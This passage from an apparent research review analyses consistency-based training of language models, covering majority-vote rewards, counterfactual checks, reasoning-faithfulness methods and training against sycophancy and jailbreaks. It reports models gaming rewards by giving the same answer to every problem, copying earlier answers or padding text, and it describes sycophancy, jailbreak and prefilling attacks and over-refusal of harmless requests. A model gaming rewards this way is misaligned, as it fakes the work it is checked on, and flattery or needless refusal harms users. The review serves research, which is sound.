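If β is 1, the probability of a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. The formula does not include the true answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already proved a similar result, that the most likely answer's probability goes to 1 whether or not the answer is right.

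Both results are about each question in isolation, but in real training, improvements on one question can carry over to others. Wilson and colleagues tested their vote-trained model on 66 hard problems that it hadn't trained on and whose majority answer had been wrong. After 20 updates, the majority answer was right on 13 of them. Training on true answers still worked better. On a standard 500-problem MATH test, the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward and to 84.5% with true answers.

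With longer training, accuracy can collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among its own 32 solutions to a problem. When the model trained on MATH or on past problems from the AIME competition, its peak accuracy on other tests matched that of training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same point, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

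Giving the same answer to every question is the best possible strategy under a voting reward, because the model then always agrees with itself. For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is to say "yes" every time. In the problem about Carla's download, "yes" would be right for about four in five of the doubled files, so an accuracy check on those questions might not reveal the strategy.

Later studies found the same pattern in other models:

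- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested five rewards based on agreement or confidence on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 updates.
- Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that voting improved only models with extra maths pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B got better at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates.
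- *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp fall in the accuracy of the votes themselves for three Qwen models trained on MATH.

Problem difficulty probably contributes to the collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse considerably by training on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify from vote counts alone.

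They also tried two other remedies. One was to stop training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak. The other was to collect all the model's votes before training and keep those labels fixed, which made training stable and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues are less positive about fixed labels. In their runs, the labels were almost as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the update that true answers would have produced. The two findings are compatible if fixed labels make training slower as well as more stable.

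A small training set helps too. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, models trained on 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse in 600 updates, while those trained on 512 or more did. Training on 32 problems led to gains on other maths tests even when the problems were chosen because nearly all their majority answers were wrong. This is probably because the model can settle on an answer to each of a few problems without changing much else.

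Prasad and colleagues' procedure includes most of these protections. It fixes the labels within each round, drops problems with close votes, stops after two or three rounds and picks checkpoints using known answers. Training on votes did about as well as training on true answers under these limits, so developers shouldn't expect the same result from an open-ended run.

### Changing a question and changing it back

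Voting has nothing specifically to do with causes. *Better Think Thrice* introduces a form of agreement that does, called double counterfactual consistency. The model goes through three steps in one continuous answer:

1. It answers the original question.
2. It makes up a change to the question and answers the changed version.
3. It makes up a second change that undoes the first, and answers again.

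The check passes if the first and third answers match. At the party where Anna's good mood keeps Dave happy, a model might answer that he is happy, that he would not be if Anna were unhappy, and that he is happy once her mood is restored. In one of the paper's examples, a shop sells 40 televisions, 25 of them of one type. The model introduces a hypothetical promotion on another type, which cuts the 25 to 20, then cancels the promotion and gets back to 25.

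No step requires a true answer, so a model can be wrong about the original question and still pass. The paper presents this as an advantage because it separates causal reasoning from accuracy. A model can also pass with a wrong middle answer, contrary to what the paper argues, because a correctly restored question is the original one, which the model can answer without using the middle answer. A model that ignored every supposition would say that Dave is happy three times and pass the test for every party. The causal-consistency target of Hüyük and colleagues would expose this failure because it compares the counterfactual answer with the truth.

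A model can also fail the check without misunderstanding the original problem. In another example, a woman has 62 toys and the question is how many are bouncy balls. Phi-4 correctly answered 14, then 22 when the total was changed to 70. To undo the change, it set the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from eight to six. Its arithmetic was correct for that altered problem, but it gave 16 instead of the original answer of 14.

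#### As a measure and as a filter

The paper tested six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. It compared each model's consistency, the share of questions on which it passed the check, with its accuracy when asked the same question twice. On GSM8K, most models were more accurate than consistent, which the paper takes as a sign of memorised answers. The same result could also occur if an exact reversal is hard to write, as with the toys. On CruxEval, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, models were generally more consistent than accurate. Both scores were low on MATH.

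As a filter, the check rejects an answer when its first and third steps disagree, and the model generates a new one until they match, which took about four attempts on average. The main tests used altered GSM8K problems, some with an added condition and some with irrelevant information. Filtering clearly improved accuracy on both kinds, compared with asking directly or showing the model two worked examples. Qwen models were an exception on the problems with irrelevant information, because the examples that taught them the three-step format lowered their accuracy. Without those examples, filtering helped them too.

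The results were mixed elsewhere. On counterfactual versions of the CruxEval problems, Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original GSM8K, filtering added little or nothing beyond the worked examples.

These comparisons leave out an obvious control, asking the same question twice and resampling until the two answers match. This would also remove unstable answers, but without a counterfactual step. Until someone runs this control, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from changing the question and changing it back.

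#### As a training reward

The paper also used the check as a reward in GRPO, training on small batches of test questions without their answers. On the altered GSM8K problems, this did slightly better than filtering.

But the first answer is still in the model's context when it writes the third, so it can earn the reward by copying. A small Llama model did this after five passes through the data, one more than the usual four. In the problem, Randolph is 55 and five years older than Sydney, but his age counts as 0 unless he is at least 63 years older than her. The model claimed that 55 is at least 63 and answered 55. It then failed to undo its own change to the question, reasoned towards a different answer, and wrote 55 again. Because the first and third answers matched, this wrong answer would have earned the full reward.

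The paper describes early stopping as key to avoiding this shortcut. A developer with some known answers could use them to decide when to stop, as Shafayat and colleagues did, but without any it would be hard to tell real improvement from copying. The paper also suggests running the three steps as separate conversations and passing on only the previous answer, though this takes more compute. Separate conversations would prevent copying from the first step to the third, but a model could still pass by giving the same answer to everything.

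### Agreement between sentences in long answers

Voting on whole answers requires short final answers that a program can compare, and a biography doesn't have one. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, vote on sentences instead. They sample 30 answers to each question, split them into sentences and group sentences with similar meanings. A sentence adds 1 to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts 1 if it is the only member. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

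They trained Phi-3 mini and Llama-3 8B on about 2,100 questions from LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, and tested the models on other LongFact questions and on biographies. FactAlign, the comparison method, trains on claims that a program has checked against Wikipedia. Each cell gives the percentage of claims that were supported, then the average number of claims per answer.

| Model and test | Before training | FactAlign | Sentence agreement |
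|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, LongFact | 79.8 / 121 | 83.3 / 120 | 82.1 / 144 |
| Llama-3 8B, biographies | 55.9 / 61 | 57.1 / 57 | 58.0 / 68 |
| Phi-3 mini, LongFact | 78.0 / 90 | 81.2 / 114 | 84.6 / 71 |
| Phi-3 mini, biographies | 41.7 / 88 | 47.1 / 101 | 51.8 / 67 |

Sentence agreement beat FactAlign on accuracy in three of the four rows, but for Phi-3 mini, part of the gain came from making fewer claims. Multiplying accuracy by the number of claims suggests that a biography contained about 37 supported claims before training and 35 afterwards, while unsupported claims fell from about 52 to 32. FactAlign produced about 48 supported claims but also 53 unsupported ones. Which method is better depends on whether the reader cares more about missing facts or false ones.

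The scoring rule explains the shorter answers. In the training data, Phi-3 mini produced about three unmatched sentences for every group of matching ones, compared with 1.8 for Llama-3 8B. Shorter answers incurred fewer penalties, so they tended to be preferred. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the model made about 100 claims per biography, but only 46.9% were supported.

A second round of training raised Phi-3 mini's average agreement score on biographies from 1.27 to 2.30, but the share of supported claims fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues blame the drop on overfitting to the LongFact questions. The model also made about 81 claims after the second round, up from 67, so it produced slightly more supported claims as well as more unsupported ones.

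## Preferring answers that fit the model's reasoning or survive a changed prompt

Voting compares several answers to the same question. A developer can also compare an answer with the reasoning that supposedly led to it, or with the answer the model gives when someone adds flattery or a trick to the prompt. Researchers also call agreement in these comparisons "consistency", and have trained models on both kinds.

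### Breaking a step of the reasoning

A model can write out sensible reasoning that has no effect on its answer. For example, it might explain that Anna and Bill are both happy and conclude that Dave is happy, when it would have answered "yes" after any other explanation. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, train against this with a method called both causal consistency regularization and counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR). Despite the similar name, it has little to do with the causal-consistency target of Hüyük and colleagues. In CSR, the cause is the written reasoning and the effect is the model's answer.

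Training works like this:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A small editor model changes one to three steps, for example by turning a minus into a plus.
3. A program checks that the reasoning was valid before the edit and invalid after it. Otherwise, training skips the next step.
4. The model works out its answer probabilities again from the edited reasoning, and the loss rewards a large change.

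The loss is:

loss = −log P(true answer) − λ × KL(answer probabilities with the original reasoning ‖ with the edited reasoning)

Akter and colleagues usually set λ to 0.5. If a model gives "yes", the right answer about Dave, a probability of 90%, the first term is 0.11. If an edit to the reasoning leaves that probability at 90%, the second term is zero. If the edit lowers it to 10%, the KL divergence is 1.76 and the total loss falls to −0.77.

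The main experiments used Llama-2-13B. Sensitivity in the table is the share of correctly answered questions on which an edit changes the answer. Each cell gives the percentage for ordinary fine-tuning, then for CSR.

| Test | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 / 80.5 | 22.4 / 85.1 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 78.1 / 77.2 | 25.1 / 84.6 |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | 76.8 / 76.1 | 19.8 / 82.3 |
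| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 70.8 / 70.1 | 28.7 / 67.3 |

Sensitivity rises greatly, while accuracy falls by less than a percentage point. With a majority vote over several solutions, the CSR model scores higher than the ordinary one on GSM8K, at 85.7% versus 84.1%.

Confusion from odd text doesn't seem to explain the CSR model's high sensitivity score, though it could raise the score because any change of answer counts. On HotpotQA, harmless rewording left the CSR model's answer unchanged 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

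It is less clear that we should want a model to be this sensitive to edits in its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, an edit turns 20 − 8 into 20 + 8. The ordinary model still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28. But 12 is the right answer, and the question is still in the prompt. CSR would penalise a model that noticed the error and ignored it. That may be reasonable if someone has to monitor the model by reading its reasoning, but it's a strange thing to want from a model whose reasoning contains mistakes. In about 15% of GSM8K cases, the edit changed something irrelevant to the answer, and the CSR model changed its answer in 47% of those. Akter and colleagues list this as a weakness because they consider 47% low, but ideally it would be zero.

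The loss contains the true answer, and the checking program adds a second source of truth, so the CSR results don't show whether training would work without an answer key. On new datasets, the gain shrinks to about a third. Training on GSM8K raised sensitivity on SVAMP from 28.1% to 49.3%, and training on ProofWriter raised it on LogicNLI from 19.4% to 38.7%. The tasks are still familiar, since SVAMP is also school arithmetic and LogicNLI is also logic. The transfer results don't include accuracy. Transfer to new kinds of edit was better. After training on edits to arithmetic signs, sensitivity to edited comparisons was 71.4%, against 12.3% for the ordinary model, though this test also used GSM8K.

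### Accuracy and coherence in one reward

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) combines accuracy and the answer's dependence on the reasoning in a single reward. Its method, CE-PO, scores three links: from the question to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from the question directly to the answer. For each link, it measures how a tiny change in the numbers representing the earlier words would change the probability of the later ones. It then repeats the measurement with the earlier words shuffled and removes whatever influence remains, since that can't depend on meaning. Without this correction, the model learned to raise its reward by writing until it hit the length limit.

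The reward is:

reward = [w₀ × accuracy^p + w₁ × s₁^p + w₂ × s₂^p + w₃ × s₃^p]^(1/p)

The three s values are the link scores, and the accuracy and link scores all lie between 0 and 1. The default weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.1 for each link, and the exponent p defaults to 0.2. This exponent sets how far a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. When p is very high, only the highest score counts, and when it is very negative, only the lowest does.

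For example, if one answer has an accuracy of 0.9 and link scores of 0.3, and another scores 0.6 on everything, the second gets a reward of 0.6 whatever the value of p. The first gets 0.87 when p is 10, 0.72 when p is 1, 0.66 when p is 0.2 and 0.49 when p is −2. Of these values, only −2 gives the second, more coherent answer the higher reward.

Wang and colleagues tested several settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

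| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.6 |
| Accuracy only | 43.8 |
| p = 10 | 42.9 |
| p = 1 | 46.2 |
| p = 0.2 (default) | 50.7 (49.4 in the main comparison) |
| p = −2 | 48.0 |
| Link scores only | 46.9 |
| Default p, one link left out | 27.8 to 32.2 |

These figures show hardly any trade-off between coherence and measured accuracy. The best setting is in the middle, and rewarding coherence alone, with no truth signal, beats rewarding accuracy alone. However, GPT-4o-mini marked the responses and was told to pass one only if the final answer was right and the reasoning was valid, so the accuracy score includes part of what CE-PO rewards. The effect of this stricter marking is visible on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no causal questions, where no model in the main comparison reached 50%, the score expected from random guessing if only the answer counted. A model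 could have gained several points without giving more right answers, so whether CE-PO lowers the share of right answers remains unknown.

The accuracy part of the reward is also weak because it measures how similar an answer's text is to the text of the true answer, which is imprecise when the answer is a number or a "no". When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a right-or-wrong judgment, the average was 43.0%, no better than the untrained model. So CE-PO has not been shown to improve on the exact marking that most of the GRPO studies in this report used.

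I would also be careful in interpreting the link scores. Each score is the share of the total influence that lies along its strongest direction. Halving all the influence leaves the score unchanged, so it measures how concentrated the influence is but doesn't measure how strong it is. Reasoning that barely affected the answer could still score highly.

The test sets differed from the training sets but covered similar material, such as maths, law and causal questions. Across five models, CE-PO with GRPO beat the accuracy-only reward by 2 to 7 points. Wang and colleagues also tested one model on 200 questions from each of three benchmarks less similar to the training data. Gains were largest on programming knowledge, which is clearly a new subject, and smallest on TruthfulQA.

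### Explanations that use the same words as the decision

DPO itself appears in Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They asked whether an explanation written after an answer relies on the same words in the question as the answer did. They built pairs as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. A method called LIME blanks out words of the question many times and records how the probability of the answer changes, which gives each word an importance score.
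3. The model writes five explanations of its answer, and LIME scores the words again for each.
4. The explanation whose ranking of the words agrees best with the answer's ranking becomes the preferred one, and the explanation that agrees least becomes the rejected one.

No step uses the true answer, so if the model picked wrongly, DPO trains it to explain the wrong choice by citing the words that led to it. Admoni and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well an explanation matches those words and whether the choice is right.

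The table shows Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. Agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. ECQA and CODAH test common sense, and the two ARC sets test school science.

| Trained on → tested on | Agreement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA → ECQA | 0.182 → 0.206 | 70.3 → 69.7 |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Easy | 0.120 → 0.149 | 87.7 → 86.8 |
| ECQA → CODAH | 0.195 → 0.216 | 81.3 → 77.7 |
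| ARC-Easy → CODAH | 0.195 → 0.217 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| ECQA → ARC-Challenge | 0.118 → 0.135 | 76.2 → 73.9 |
| ARC-Easy → ARC-Challenge | 0.118 → 0.133 | 76.2 → 73.5 |

Most of the gain carries over to other datasets, including from common sense to science, but it is only about 0.02 on a correlation that was already low. Admoni and colleagues say that accuracy doesn't suffer, which is roughly true on the training datasets. In the transfer tests, the 8B model lost up to 3.6 points. The largest loss was on CODAH, where it amounts to ten of 278 questions, and a smaller Llama model showed no consistent loss. A repeat on Qwen2.5-7B found essentially no effect.

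A worse problem is that the preference labels depend on the scoring method. Admoni and colleagues scored the explanations again with layer integrated gradients, which calculates importance from the model's internal gradients. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five items would agree just as often. Training with one method also brought no reliable gain when measured by the other. The model therefore learned something that transfers between datasets, but it's hard to say that it learned "relying on the same words".

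Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred explanations alone lowered agreement on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107, so the rejected explanations mattered here, unlike in Pan and colleagues' results for general requests. The experiments also used a β between 5 and 9, whereas 0.1 is typical. At such high values, a pair has little further effect on training once the odds of the preferred explanation have risen by about half, which may be why so little changed.

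In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect which strategy the model used. In two-digit multiplication, for instance, the probe detects whether the model adds up the partial products it has written down or recalls a result. For DPO and GRPO, a response earns one point for a correct answer and another if its written reasoning matches the strategy the probe detected.

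DPO improved the match for all three models on all three tasks. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, and on multiplication it rose by 8 to 16 points. Hong and colleagues then replaced the written partial products with wrong ones. On the multiplication problems where training had improved the match, this changed the output 72% of the time, up from 29%. This is good evidence that the answer had come to depend on the written steps.

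The improvement carried over between answering questions that need an intermediate fact and admitting to having used a hint, but not to or from multiplication. Hong and colleagues explain that in the first two tasks the model had only learned to report its reasoning more honestly, while in multiplication it had learned to calculate differently. This seems right to me, and it suggests that "faithful reasoning" involves several skills.

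*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to altered prompts. This raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 points on prompts with a planted cue, such as a hint at an answer, but the gain was 2 points for ordinary changes to the prompt. Training also didn't help with cues that argue against an answer instead of for one, even though that test is very close to the training task.

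### The same answer with and without flattery

Models often agree with whatever the user seems to believe, a habit called sycophancy. They also sometimes answer a dangerous request that they would normally refuse if the user wraps it in a role-play or other trick, called a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures of consistency, because the model behaves well on the clean prompt and badly on the wrapped one. They compared three ways of training on such prompts:

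- **DPO** uses the wrapped prompt. The preferred answer is what the model said to the clean prompt, and the rejected answer is what it said to the wrapped one.
- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** is supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, with no rejected ones.
- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** ignores the answers and trains the model's internal activity on the wrapped prompt to match its activity on the clean one.

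None of these targets depends on the right answer, so a model that is wrong on the clean prompt learns to stay wrong under pressure. Building the training prompts does use some information about the right response, though. The sycophancy prompts always suggest a wrong answer, so writing them required the answer key. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused in their clean form but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak.

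For the sycophancy tests, each cell shows how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the user makes no suggestion.

| Model | Before | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
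| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

General ability is mostly preserved, with no loss above 2.5 points. DPO's results differed from those of the other methods. It was by far the best method for the weakest model, but it made Gemini more sycophantic than before.

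The paper doesn't explain this, but the cause may be how the pairs are built. When a model isn't swayed by the suggestion, its clean and wrapped answers will usually be the same choice in slightly different words, and DPO will still make one of them less likely. Models that resist more before training will have more of these pairs. In the table, DPO's effect falls almost steadily from a 23-point gain for the least resistant model to a 13-point loss for the most resistant. Dropping pairs whose two answers agree would be an easy fix. Irpan and colleagues describe such a filter only for jailbreaks, where DPO did well.

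The next table gives the jailbreak results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in percent.

| Measure | Before | DPO | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Successful attacks, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 83.7 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

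DPO and BCT stop nearly all the attacks, but the model then refuses many harmless requests that merely look dangerous. This side effect is much larger than any in the sycophancy tests, though the two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts. After BCT on jailbreaks, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, about 5 points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy experiment. If the two tests were run the same way, BCT also reduced the model's general ability.

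All the test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, but the kind of pressure was the same. The sycophancy test again had a user suggesting a wrong answer, and the jailbreak tests mixed tricks from training with new ones, with the results reported together.

### From one kind of pressure to another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, training Gemma 3 27B against one kind of pressure and testing it on others. The two kinds of pressure they added are frustration, where the user rejects every answer until the model's replies sound distressed, and prefilling, where an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Lower is better in every column, and the columns use different scales.

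| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The last two rows use BCT, and the sycophancy row uses a relative of ACT. Scores on samples of two general benchmarks hardly moved.

Gautam and colleagues highlight that training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy. The same training didn't reduce jailbreaks, whose success rate went from 49% to 51%, so the drop in sycophancy didn't come from a defence against jailbreaks that then generalized. Training against frustration had the most worrying side effect, raising the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is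 appropriate when a user is rude but not when a request is dangerous. Training for consistency with the clean prompt doesn't distinguish between these cases.
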